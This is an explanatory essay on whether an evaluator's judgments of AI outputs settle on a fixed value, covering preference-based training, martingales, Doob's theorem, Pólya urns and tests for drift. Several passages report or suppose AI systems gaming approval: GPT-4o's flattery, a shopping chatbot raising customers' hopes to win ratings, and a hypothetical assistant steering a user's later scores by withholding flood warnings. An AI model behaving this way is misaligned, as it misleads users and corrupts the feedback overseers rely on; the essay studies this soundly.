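# Whether an evaluator's judgments settle on a fixed value or keep changing with the evaluator

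## What it means for judgments to settle or drift

Developers train many AI systems on approval. People rate a system's outputs or say which of two answers they prefer, and training makes the kind of behavior they liked more frequent. The evaluator is whoever does the judging, whether a person, a group or another model. A judgment is the score, from 0 to 1, that an evaluator gives to one fixed thing at one moment.

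Judgments of the same thing can change over time. Some researchers and developers therefore want to train AI on the judgments people would make later, after seeing more evidence and thinking more. That helps only if later judgments settle, and if the value they settle on does not depend on chance events along the way or on the AI being judged.

### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, and developers then adjust its behavior. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which developers train a preference model on records of what people preferred and use its output as the reward while fine-tuning the language model. Developers now also write training material from published specifications of good conduct, but human feedback is still central.

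Lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describe a method in which an evaluator picks one of two stretches of behavior. The method assumes that each has a hidden score, s₁ and s₂, and that the probability of picking the first is σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). That probability is 50 percent if the scores are equal, about 73 percent if the first leads by one point, and about 88 percent if it leads by two. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and the AI then learns to act in ways that score highly. In other schemes, people give scores directly. In either case, the fitting treats a judgment made in ten seconds the same as one made after living with the consequences.

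### Why immediate approval misleads

OpenAI ran into this when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become flattering. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its training signals, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight from then on.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured the gap between early and late approval. They trained two versions of a small language model to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the customer. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, the other from ratings given after the outcome of the purchase. Two hundred people then tried the models in a made-up shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and questioned the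 chatbot about products whose features the shop did not display. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the service again. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for the model trained on immediate ratings, and went from 3.69 to 3.71 for the other. A developer who collected only the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that mostly did not.

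Liang and colleagues explain that a rating given on the spot depends on what the customer expects to happen, and that the chatbot's own words shape that expectation. Raising the customer's hopes can therefore be an easier way to get a good rating than giving good advice.

Approval can also mislead without flattery. People often approve of a step because of where it leads, and a learning method may then treat the step as the goal. Van Roy's example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In one experiment, a program learned its rewards from people's choices between short stretches of play, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

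### Waiting for a later verdict, or predicting one

Evaluators could be asked again once the results are known, but this is slow, and people would have to suffer the results of bad advice first. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome. After the customer decides, a model of the world generates what would probably follow, and the evaluator sees that before rating. The developers can keep the chatbot's sales talk out of the simulation, so that the chatbot can't raise its rating by promising a good outcome.

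An older proposal replaces actual ratings with predicted ones. *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an AI called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because these ratings are hypothetical, the imagined Hugh can have hours for each decision, along with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight.

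The scores in such a scheme have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected score of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give 0.999 to a needless detour and 0 to crossing a bridge that collapses, the detour has the higher expected score, so Arthur takes it.

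The Arbital essay maintains that the overseer, Hugh, may grow wiser while his values stay the same. It later concedes that very long thought might alter his priorities, so it prefers a few hours of thinking at a desk to some outlandish process of reflection. More thinking should make Hugh a better guide if his values stay fixed, but if thinking changes them, the answer depends partly on how long and in what way he thinks, and a prediction of what he "would say" has to specify both. A verdict reached under specified better conditions is an idealized judgment, and whether it has one definite content is a separate question.

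### One piece of advice, scored once a year

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant where to live. It advises her to leave the capital for a small town on the coast, and she goes. Once a year she rereads the saved advice and scores it from 0 to 1. The text stays the same, so any change in her score must come from something else.

People do act on advice of this sort. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 percent of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, against about 60 percent of the control group. Their well-being was not lastingly better than the control group's. The follow-up asked how people felt and what they had done,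 but didn't ask them to score the same advice again. Still, it draws attention to the fact that people giving yearly scores to advice they have taken are already living with its results. By her fifth score, the woman on the coast has had five years of sea air and local friends, and no experience of the five years she would have spent in the capital.

Suppose her score rises from 0.6 one year to 0.7 the next. Her record would contain the same 0.7 whichever of several causes produced it. She may have been careless, and might have written 0.65 an hour later. She may have learned a fact, for instance that the railway line to her office will stay open. Or she may know nothing new and judge by a different standard. A standard is the set of values and criteria an evaluator judges by at a given time, as distinct from the facts she knows. Hers has changed if she used to rank towns by career prospects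 and now ranks them by how quiet they are. If she still talks to the assistant every week, it may also have helped produce the new score, by choosing which facts she hears about or by influencing what she cares about.

The published models differ in how many of these changes they allow. Liang and colleagues give the user one fixed set of preferences, so in their theory a later rating improves on an earlier one because it rests on better facts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption. It labels the person's current way of valuing things θ and writes the reward for an event as R_θ. The same event can then have different rewards under θ and θ′, and the AI's actions can help move the person from one to the other.

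Some evidence suggests that contact with an AI changes the people who judge it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. The model either remembered their earlier sessions, had a profile of them from a questionnaire, or had no information about them. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than whether the model had information about them. All three groups talked to an AI, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day. Five days is also short compared with a yearly record. Still, if five days of contact can change how competent an adviser seems, a developer has little reason to assume that the woman was the same judge when she gave her fifth score as when she gave her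 first.

### Expected scores and drift

A target is the quantity that the judgments should estimate. The target is fixed if its value does not depend on when or how the evaluator judges, or on the route she took to her judgment. To tell whether a series of scores is approaching a fixed target, we need to distinguish surprising changes from predictable ones, which we can do using conditional expectation. The conditional expectation of next year's score is the average of the scores the evaluator might give, each weighted by its probability given everything known today.

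Suppose she scores the advice at 0.6 in a year when the railway's future is undecided. There is a 25 percent chance that the line stays open, in which case her score will be 0.9, and a 75 percent chance that it closes, in which case it will be 0.5. Her expected score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as today's. Her score is certain to change, but the expected change is zero. If she is also known to grow fonder of any place she lives in, which adds 0.1 a year to her score whether or not the line closes, the two possible scores become 1.0 and 0.6, and the expected score is 0.7. The difference of 0.1 is drift, the part of a change that someone could have predicted from what was already known.

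Scores can drift and still settle. If the evaluator's score closes half of the remaining distance to 0.8 each year, it runs 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and so on. The scores drift because anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict every step. They also settle, because they approach 0.8 and stay near it, which makes 0.8 their limit. Today's score is then a poor forecast of her final one, and a developer can do better by correcting for the pattern. A sequence without drift is a martingale. For scores between 0 and 1, a theorem guarantees that a martingale has a limit, but it doesn't guarantee that every route has the same limit.

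### Where the scores can end up

We can imagine replaying the woman's life many times from the day she got the advice, with different jobs, neighbors, books and chance meetings, and recording the yearly scores each time.

If the scores end near the same number, say 0.7, in every replay, then early scores are rough estimates of a fixed target and late scores are better ones. A developer can wait for a late score or train a model to predict it. That leaves the practical questions of how long to wait and how large the error is in the meantime.

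They might instead settle in every replay, but on different numbers. In one life the neighbors take her sailing in the first summer and she ends at 0.9. In another she spends the first winter alone, comes to dislike the town and ends at 0.3. This route dependence is easy to miss because each life, seen alone, produces a steady row of scores that looks just like the favorable case. A developer who trains on the scores from the first life rewards the assistant for something the neighbors did. Predicting her final score doesn't solve the problem, because if the two lives are equally likely, the best forecast is 0.6, a score she settles on in neither.

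Alternatively, the scores may never settle. She gives 0.8 in years when she wants quiet and 0.4 in years when she wants company, and keeps alternating for as long as anyone asks. "Her later judgment" then depends on which date someone chooses. Training on her judgment from year five could reward advice that training on her judgment from year eight would punish.

In the remaining case, the scores settle where the AI pushed them. The assistant keeps in touch, mentions the town's festivals but not its flood warnings, and answers her doubts until she arrives at 0.9. If it had recommended a mountain village and defended that choice as diligently, she would have given the village 0.9. Influence is not a problem if the assistant tells her true things she would have found out anyway, because she then reaches the same score as she would by the other routes. It is a problem when different conduct by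 the AI would have produced a different final score. Training on that score then rewards persuasion as much as good advice, and a longer wait gives the assistant more time to persuade.

Sharma and colleagues found traces of this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They searched 1.5 million conversations for exchanges with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Anthropic reports that severe cases were rare. Their frequency ranged from about one conversation in 10,000 for some kinds of distortion to about one in 1,000 for others. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the AI's words or adopted its value judgments and there were signs of actual harm, often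 including regret. It stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Some people with such beliefs had ended relationships or relocated, and most of them still held the beliefs. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and the researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so it is unknown how many of those affected would still approve a year later.

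## What the convergence theorem proves and what it leaves open

Later judgments are most likely to work as a target when the evaluator has one fixed question in mind and only learns more about it. Her scores then have no drift, and a theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that they settle. But scores can also settle when the question has no right answer, and the theorem puts no limit on how long settling takes.

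### Estimates of a fixed target do not drift

Let V be the target, a number from 0 to 1 that stays the same however long the evaluator thinks. For the woman who moved to the coast, V could be the score that the advice deserves by her present standard once all the facts are in. She doesn't know V. In year n she has a body of information, Iₙ, and her judgment is her best estimate given that information:

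Mₙ = E[V | Iₙ]

The right-hand side is the conditional expectation of V given Iₙ. A martingale has no drift, so its expected next value equals its present one: E[Mₙ₊₁ | Iₙ] = Mₙ. Her judgments meet this condition, as we can see by taking today's expectation of next year's judgment:

E[Mₙ₊₁ | Iₙ] = E[ E[V | Iₙ₊₁] | Iₙ ] = E[V | Iₙ] = Mₙ

The first step substitutes the definition of Mₙ₊₁. The second uses the tower property of expectations, under which averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once if next year's information includes this year's. The last step applies the definition of Mₙ.

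Suppose her life in the town could turn out in four equally likely ways, in which the advice would deserve 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. Her first judgment is the average, 0.6. Over the year she learns whether she is in the better half or the worse half, so her next judgment is either 0.9 or 0.3. These two judgments are equally likely and average to 0.6, the same as her first judgment.

Besides a fixed V, the derivation requires that she forget nothing, because otherwise Iₙ₊₁ does not include Iₙ and the two-stage averaging fails. "Expected" must also refer to the probabilities she herself uses. If a neighbor who knows the town well gives the better half a probability of 3/4, he expects her next score to be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. He therefore expects her score to drift upward by 0.15, although she expects no drift.

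### Why scores without drift must settle

Doob's theorem implies that a martingale whose values stay between 0 and 1 has a limit with probability one. Exceptions are possible, in the way that a fair coin could land heads forever, but their total probability is zero.

A sequence without a limit either runs off to infinity, which the scale from 0 to 1 rules out, or keeps swinging. To see why a martingale can't keep swinging, imagine a trader who can buy and sell a share whose price always equals the evaluator's current score. He buys when the score falls below 0.4 and sells when it next rises above 0.6, so he earns at least 0.2 on every completed swing. At worst, he is left holding a worthless share that he bought for less than 0.4.

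In a martingale the expected change at every step is zero, so no rule for buying and selling has a positive expected profit. The trader's expected earnings therefore can't exceed his expected loss, which is at most 0.4. At 0.2 per swing, the expected number of completed swings is at most two, however many years the record lasts. The same reasoning works for any two levels, so the score can't swing forever between any pair of them and must approach a single value.

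### The limit need not equal the target

By Lévy's upward theorem, the estimates approach the expectation of V given all the information the evaluator will ever receive. If that information determines V, the limit equals V. For example, someone who watches endless flips of a coin eventually learns its bias, because the share of heads approaches it.

If the information never determines V, the limit is only the best available guess. The woman's verdict on the advice may depend on how the same years in the capital would have gone, which she can't learn by living on the coast. Suppose the advice deserves 0.9 if the capital would have made her miserable and 0.5 if she would have done well there, and she considers the two equally likely. She can then give 0.7 every year for the rest of her life, and this settled score will be off by 0.2 in either case.

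An evaluator who ignores the evidence can also settle on a fixed value. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, consider a forecaster who makes the same forecast whatever the data. His forecasts converge at once. Small changes from one forecast to the next can therefore mean either that the forecaster has good reason to be nearly certain or that he is barely using the evidence.

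Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence. If the government will decide on the railway in year 40, and the woman learns nothing else important before then, her score can stay at 0.6 for 39 years and then jump to 0.9 or fall to 0.5. This sequence can still be a martingale. A developer who stopped collecting scores after ten identical ones would wrongly conclude that her judgment had settled.

The total amount of movement is limited. The yearly changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the final value, which can't exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. At most 25 years can therefore have a typical change of 0.1 or more, meaning an expected squared change of at least 0.01. But those years could come first or be scattered over several centuries.

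### Scores can settle without a target

The argument about the trader needs only a bounded scale and a lack of drift, and it doesn't involve V. Any martingale between 0 and 1 therefore converges, whether or not its values are estimates of anything, so Doob's theorem doesn't show that judgments settle because they get closer to some fixed truth.

Drift in one direction doesn't prevent settling either. If the woman's expected score never falls from one year to the next, it can rise by at most 1 in total, because the scale ends there. So the drift has to fade, and a more general version of Doob's theorem shows that the scores themselves converge. The same holds for scores that drift only downward.

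Scores on this scale can therefore keep moving forever only if they drift predictably, the drift keeps changing direction, and the total drift in each direction is infinite. The scores that alternate between 0.8 and 0.4 are an example, since anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict every fall and rise. There would still be drift if the woman tossed a fair coin each year to choose between the two scores. Her expected next score would always be 0.6, so the expected change would be a fall of 0.2 after a score of 0.8 and a rise of 0.2 after a score of 0.4.

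A martingale on this scale has a limit, L, because it has no drift. After the fact, we can always call L the target. Mₙ = E[L | Iₙ], so every score is the best estimate of where the scores will end up. If L also answers a question that someone asked in advance, such as what a coin's bias is, the scores track a discovery, and that fixed target gives people a reason to care about L's value. If L is only where the scores stop, a developer learns from the formula only that today's score is the best forecast of the last one.

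### An urn that settles on a random number

The classic example of a limit without a target is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya used to model the spread of infectious disease. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) treats it as the basic case for a large family of processes. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with a new ball of the same color.

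The woman's yearly scores could work this way. The red balls would be the reasons she remembers in favor of the move, and the blue balls the reasons against it. Each year she recalls one reason at random, and dwelling on it gives her another of the same kind. Her score is the share of red balls, and no fact about the town affects it.

The red share is a martingale. Suppose that the urn holds t balls, of which r are red. With probability r/t the next ball is red and the share becomes (r + 1)/(t + 1). With probability (t − r)/t it is blue and the share becomes r/(t + 1). The expected next share is

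[r(r + 1) + (t − r)r] / [t(t + 1)] = r(t + 1) / [t(t + 1)] = r/t

which is the present share. Doob's theorem applies, so the share settles.

The probability that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blue draws are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). The limit is therefore uniform, so the share of red is as likely to settle near 0.1 as near 0.5 or 0.9. If two urns start out identical, their shares of red settle 1/3 apart on average.

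Early draws have the most influence. The first moves the share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth can't move it by even 0.001. The share settles because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total, and later draws are based on no better information than earlier ones. Pemantle notes that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation to understand the random limit. Researchers in several fields have rediscovered it, and economists call it "lock-in".

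Adding drift can make the limit more dependable. In a variant by Bernard Friedman, each draw adds many balls of the drawn color and a few of the other, say 1,000 and 1. The share of red balls converges to exactly 1/2 in every run, even though the self-reinforcement seems stronger than in Pólya's urn. If 90 percent of the balls are red, the next batch is on average only 89.92 percent red, and this slight pull toward the middle never stops. So scores that drift can still have a limit that doesn't depend on the route they take, whereas the limit in Pólya's urn, where scores have no drift, depends almost entirely on the route.

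Friedman's urn also shows that a guaranteed limit can mean little in practice. A growth rate that Pemantle reports implies that the share's distance from 1/2 shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/1001), where n is the number of draws. Halving that distance takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws, so anyone watching a real urn of this kind would see a share that had apparently settled at a value other than 1/2.

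Drift can also push the share to an extreme. In another variant that Pemantle describes, someone draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and then adds a ball of whichever color came up more often. The majority color's share tends to grow, and the share ends at 0 or 1. It can't settle at 1/2, because random draws always move it away from 1/2 and the drift then carries it further.

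### Why a single record cannot separate learning from self-reinforcement

Suppose someone picks a coin's bias at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then flips the coin repeatedly. An observer knows how the bias was picked but not its value, and estimates it from the flips. After k heads in n flips, her estimate by the laws of probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This equals the red share in Pólya's urn after k red draws out of n.

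The match extends to the probability of every possible record. The urn produces red, red, blue with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For the coin, the probability of heads, heads, tails is the average of p²(1 − p) over all biases p, which is also 1/12. In both cases the order doesn't affect the probability, so blue, red, red also has probability 1/12. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property exchangeable. Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of two outcomes has the same probabilities as flips of a coin whose bias someone picked at random before the first flip and never changed.

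The coin's flips reveal a number that was fixed before the first flip, whereas the urn's draws create the number on which the share settles. Yet any given record is equally likely under either process, so no statistical test on a single record of scores can distinguish them, even if the record never ends. A developer would have to examine the mechanism behind the scores, or restart the process and check whether it settles on the same number, as it would with the same coin but generally would not with a second urn.

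Fortini and Petrone caution that a common phrasing of de Finetti's theorem can misleadingly suggest that a true distribution exists. In their view, exchangeability describes how an observer uses information, not the physical process that generates the data.

Pemantle calls the exchangeability of Pólya's urn a stroke of luck, since few related processes have it. Fortini and Petrone describe a more general result that requires only that the forecasts of the next outcome form a martingale. Even without exchangeability, the forecasts and the observed frequencies then converge to the same random limit, and the later part of the sequence looks more and more like flips of a coin with a fixed bias. So if an evaluator's past approvals make her more likely to approve again, but her probability of approving has no expected drift, her late record will look like that of someone who has discovered a fixed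 value.

Something similar can happen when a language model acts as the evaluator. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times, adding each answer to the text the model read before giving the next. They tracked the probabilities the model assigned to the options. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and a common-sense question, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. When the researchers first inserted five answers the model had given independently, most of the early drift disappeared.

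Kim and colleagues use Doob's theorem to define the model's "final" belief as the limit of these probabilities. They ask whether the model becomes consistent with its own earlier answers, and set aside whether it recovers an outside truth, which may not be well defined for a general question. They acknowledge that a level average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. Their tentative explanation is a feedback loop in which the model gets information about its own uncertainty from the accumulated answers. A developer using such a model as a judge would need separate evidence, such as its accuracy on questions with known answers, to conclude that the stable probabilities were also good.

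### What happens when the standard changes

So far V has stayed fixed. Now let Vₙ be the score that the advice deserves by the standard the woman holds in year n, and let her judgment be her best estimate of it, Mₙ = E[Vₙ | Iₙ]. The tower property again allows us to average next year's judgment in two stages, so E[Mₙ₊₁ | Iₙ] = E[Vₙ₊₁ | Iₙ]. Subtracting this year's judgment gives

E[Mₙ₊₁ − Mₙ | Iₙ] = E[Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ | Iₙ]

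The left side is the drift in her judgments, and the right side is the expected change in her target. New facts add nothing to the drift, because a careful evaluator has already allowed for the chance that they will be good or bad. If she forgets nothing and her probabilities are sound, any drift must come from an expected change in her target.

Suppose the town deserves 0.9 for quiet and 0.3 for career prospects, and she gives each half the weight. Her score is 0.6. If she can foresee that quiet will have a weight of 0.6 next year, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the drift is 0.06. But if the weight of quiet is equally likely to become 0.6 or 0.4, her next score will be 0.66 or 0.54, with an average of 0.6. The drift is then zero, even though her standard is certain to change.

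A lack of drift therefore rules out only predictable changes in the evaluator's standard. If her weights change in no expected direction, her judgments still form a martingale, and on a scale from 0 to 1 they still settle. The opinion she settles on may reflect a standard she did not hold when she received the advice.

### Estimating a target that never stops moving

On a scale with no upper or lower limit, a target can keep changing forever without drift. The hidden scores that developers fit to people's choices have no such limits. Suppose the score an evaluator's standard assigns to one answer follows a random walk, moving up or down each year by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 0.01 (a typical step of 0.1). Once a year, the evaluator reports this score with a random error of variance 0.2. A developer wants to know the current score.

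If both the steps and the errors follow a normal distribution, the best estimate has a simple form. The developer starts from last year's estimate and moves it part of the way toward the new report. How far he moves it depends on how uncertain he was before the report compared with how noisy the report is. After many years the process reaches a balance. Let P be the variance of the estimate's error just after a report, q the variance of a yearly step and r the variance of the reporting error. Then

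P = (P + q)r / (P + q + r), so P² + qP − qr = 0

With q = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the positive solution is P = 0.04. Over the year, the target's step raises the error variance to 0.05. The developer then moves his estimate 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2), or one fifth, of the way toward the new report, which brings the variance back to 0.04. The variance returns to 0.04 after every later report too, so his estimate is typically off by 0.2 no matter how many reports he collects.

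For a fixed target, the average of n reports has an error variance of 0.2/n, which is 0.04 for five reports and 0.002 for a hundred. So an estimate from an endless record of the moving target is no more accurate than one from five reports on a fixed target. The developer could do much worse by assuming that the target is fixed when it isn't. If he gave equal weight to a hundred yearly reports on the moving target, his error variance would be about 0.33, because most of the reports would describe a standard the evaluator no longer held.

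Waiting doesn't solve the problem either. The target's steps add up to a variance of 0.2 over 20 years, so even a perfect measurement of the standard 20 years from now would be only as good a guide to the present one as a single noisy report made today. Having reports from many years before and after a given year helps somewhat, but it can't reduce the error variance for that year below about 0.022.

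In this example, the developer's estimates have no drift, since no one can predict whether the next change will be up or down, but they never settle. Doob's theorem for bounded martingales does not apply, because nothing confines the target to a fixed range.

### When two evaluators come to agree

If we can't tell from one evaluator's record whether she is learning or only reinforcing her own views, agreement between several evaluators might seem better evidence of learning. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem on this question in 1962. It concerns two people who start with different probabilities, see the same evidence, and update correctly each time.

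*Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) restates the theorem using P and Q for the probabilities that the two people assign to every possible stream of evidence. The theorem's central assumption is that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that Q gives zero probability to everything that P gives zero probability to. Under this assumption, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, with probability one according to Q. Both people can therefore be certain of eventual agreement only if each considers possible whatever the other considers possible.

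The convergence theorem assumes that one person's probabilities, Q, are absolutely continuous with respect to another's, P, meaning that P gives positive probability to every event that Q does. Pomatto and colleagues show that this assumption is essentially necessary. If P gives positive probability to every finite record, P can merge with Q only when the assumption holds. The theorem also relies on countable additivity, a rule for adding up the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events. Some respectable accounts of rational belief do not require that rule, and without it two people with compatible opinions can disagree forever.

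QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* compares how a skeptic and an optimist update their beliefs about a coin. The skeptic initially expects heads about 11 percent of the time and the optimist about 89 percent, but neither rules out any bias strictly between 0 and 1. In simulations that drew the coin's bias from the skeptic's beliefs, the largest difference between their probabilities for future events averaged 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. It shrank most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4 percent of the time, because the optimist had given such coins almost no probability. Their forecasts of the next flip converged much faster, differing by only about 0.014 after 500 flips. Two evaluators can therefore give similar short-term forecasts while still disagreeing considerably about the long run.

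Agreement doesn't have to grow steadily either. In a QuantEcon example with five possible states of the world, the expected disagreement rises from 0.20 to 0.23 after the first piece of evidence and falls to zero after the second. And if one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and another is certain that it is 75 percent, their forecasts of the next flip will always differ by 0.45, because no evidence can convince either of them of something they consider impossible.

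Philosophers use such results to answer the complaint that starting probabilities are merely personal. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, summarize the reply that sufficiently similar starting points lead to consensus if everyone receives the same growing stream of evidence. The same-evidence condition is hard to meet for people judging advice they have lived with. A woman who moved to the coast and a friend who stayed in the capital see different things every day, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The guarantee is also relative to the beliefs of the person who relies on it. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on the usual reading, the theorem concerns a reasoner's beliefs and does not connect them to reality.

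People can agree fully about the evidence and still disagree about what it means. A comment under an online essay, *understanding the merging of opinions with increasing*, describes Charlie, who flips a coin and reports only heads to Alice and Bob. Both start with a 40 percent probability that the coin is fair and Charlie reports honestly. Alice gives 40 percent to the coin always landing heads and 20 percent to the coin being fair and Charlie hiding the tails. Bob gives 20 percent to the first and 40 percent to the second. As the reports come in, both discard the possibility that the coin is fair and Charlie is honest. Alice ends up two-thirds sure that the coin always lands heads, and Bob ends up two-thirds sure that Charlie is hiding the tails.

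The theorem holds in this case, although the commenter offers it as one that breaks the theorem's conditions. From the start, Alice and Bob give the same probability to every series of reports, so their forecasts never differ. They disagree about something the reports can't reveal. An evaluator who sees only what an AI shows her can be in the same position, because a good result and a concealed bad one may look identical to her.

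Predictions are also only one part of a judgment. If two evaluators apply the same standard, and the evidence they eventually see determines the score, their expected scores can differ by no more than the largest difference between their probabilities, so their scores merge as their opinions do. If their standards differ, shared evidence won't remove the resulting difference in their scores. Suppose two residents agree that the coastal town deserves 0.9 for quiet and 0.3 for career prospects. One gives quiet a weight of 0.8 and scores the advice at 0.78. The other gives quiet a weight of 0.2 and scores it at 0.42. Even if they come to agree about every train, neighbor and winter storm, their scores will still be 0.36 apart.

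## How to test a record of judgments for drift

If a series of judgments is a martingale, nothing known at the time of one judgment predicts whether the next will be higher or lower. A developer can check a record for this without knowing the right judgment. The check requires the scores, their dates and a note of what was known at each date. The evaluator must also have judged the same saved text on the same scale every time.

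Suppose the woman on the coast scored her advice ten times, once a year:

| Year | Score | Change from last year | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | | |
| 2 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.0900 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +0.40 | 0.1600 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.45 | 0.2025 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −0.40 | 0.1600 |
| 8 | 0.80 | +0.45 | 0.2025 |
| 9 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.2500 |
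| 10 | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.1600 |

### Predicting the next change

The most direct test is a regression, which finds the straight-line formula that best predicts one quantity from others. Here the quantity to predict is the next change:

Mₙ₊₁ − Mₙ = a + b·Mₙ + c·Zₙ + error

Mₙ is the score in year n, and Zₙ is anything else known by then, such as the previous change or the number of conversations she has had with the assistant. In a martingale, a, b and c are all zero. If her score for the town rises by 0.1 a year whatever its level, a is 0.1 and b is zero. If her score moves halfway to 0.8 each year, a is 0.4 and b is −0.5. If b is positive and a is negative, high scores tend to rise further and low scores tend to fall further.

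Zₙ must not include anything that happened after the judgment in year n. If the government closes the railway the following spring, the closure may predict her next score very well, but a change in response to new information is not drift. The developer should also choose the predictors before looking at the scores, because with the usual 5 percent threshold, about one in twenty useless predictors will seem to work.

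For the record in the table, with the previous score as the only predictor, the best fit is a = 1.10 and b = −1.98. The formula predicts a fall of 0.48 after a score of 0.8, a rise of 0.51 after a score of 0.3, and no change after a score of about 0.56. After any other score, it predicts that the next one will be on the other side of 0.56 and 98 percent as far from it. At that rate her swings would take decades to fade, and nine changes are too few to tell whether the swings are fading at all.

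A short record also makes b look more negative than it is. With three scores, and changes d₁ and d₂ between them, the regression has only two points to fit, so its slope is (d₂ − d₁)/d₁, or d₂/d₁ − 1. In a martingale, d₂ averages zero whatever d₁ was, so the slope averages −1 even though the true value is 0. This bias shrinks as the record gets longer, but a developer can reduce it much faster by fitting one regression to the records of many evaluators or many pieces of advice. Evaluators who follow the same news will often change their scores together, so the margin of error has to allow for that.

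### Comparing movement with uncertainty

A person who keeps changing her mind should be learning something. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021) turns this idea into a test. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a score M, and uncertainty as M(1 − M), which is 0.25 when M is 0.5 and zero when M is 0 or 1. If the scores form a martingale, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

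The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(Mₙ₊₁ − Mₙ)² − [Mₙ(1 − Mₙ) − Mₙ₊₁(1 − Mₙ₊₁)] = (2Mₙ − 1)(Mₙ − Mₙ₊₁)

The factor 2Mₙ − 1 is already known in year n, and Mₙ − Mₙ₊₁ averages zero in a martingale, so their product also averages zero. The product is positive whenever a score moves toward 0.5, so too much movement means that scores tend to return to the middle of the scale, and too little means that they tend to move away from it.

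Augenblick and Rabin designed the test for probabilities of an event that will either happen or not, but the algebra works for any martingale between 0 and 1. For scores, M(1 − M) is the most uncertainty an evaluator could have, and she may have less. In the earlier example of four equally likely lives, the woman's score starts at 0.6, moves to 0.9 or 0.3, and then moves up or down by 0.1 when she learns the rest. Her movement is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10 in all four lives, well below M(1 − M) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

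The ten-year record has a movement of 1.515. Her uncertainty fell only from 0.25 to 0.21, so the movement was about 38 times what that fall would justify. Even if she had ended completely certain, the expected movement would have been at most 0.25.

A single martingale can exceed its expected movement by luck, but Markov's inequality limits how often. Because movement is never negative, a martingale with an expected movement of 0.25 has at most about a 17 percent chance (0.25 divided by 1.515) of reaching 1.515. That limit is too high to rule out luck.

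For records that start at 0.5, Augenblick and Rabin prove a stricter limit: movement exceeds 2.065 at most 5 percent of the time. Their numerical calculations suggest that the true 5 percent cut-off is near 1.31, but they have not proved this. The woman's movement of 1.515 falls between these two figures. Both are set for the most erratic martingale possible, and beliefs move much less in ordinary learning. In simulations of a person who starts at 0.5 and receives a long series of clues, each correct three times in four, only 0.2 percent of the records had a movement of 1.31 or more.

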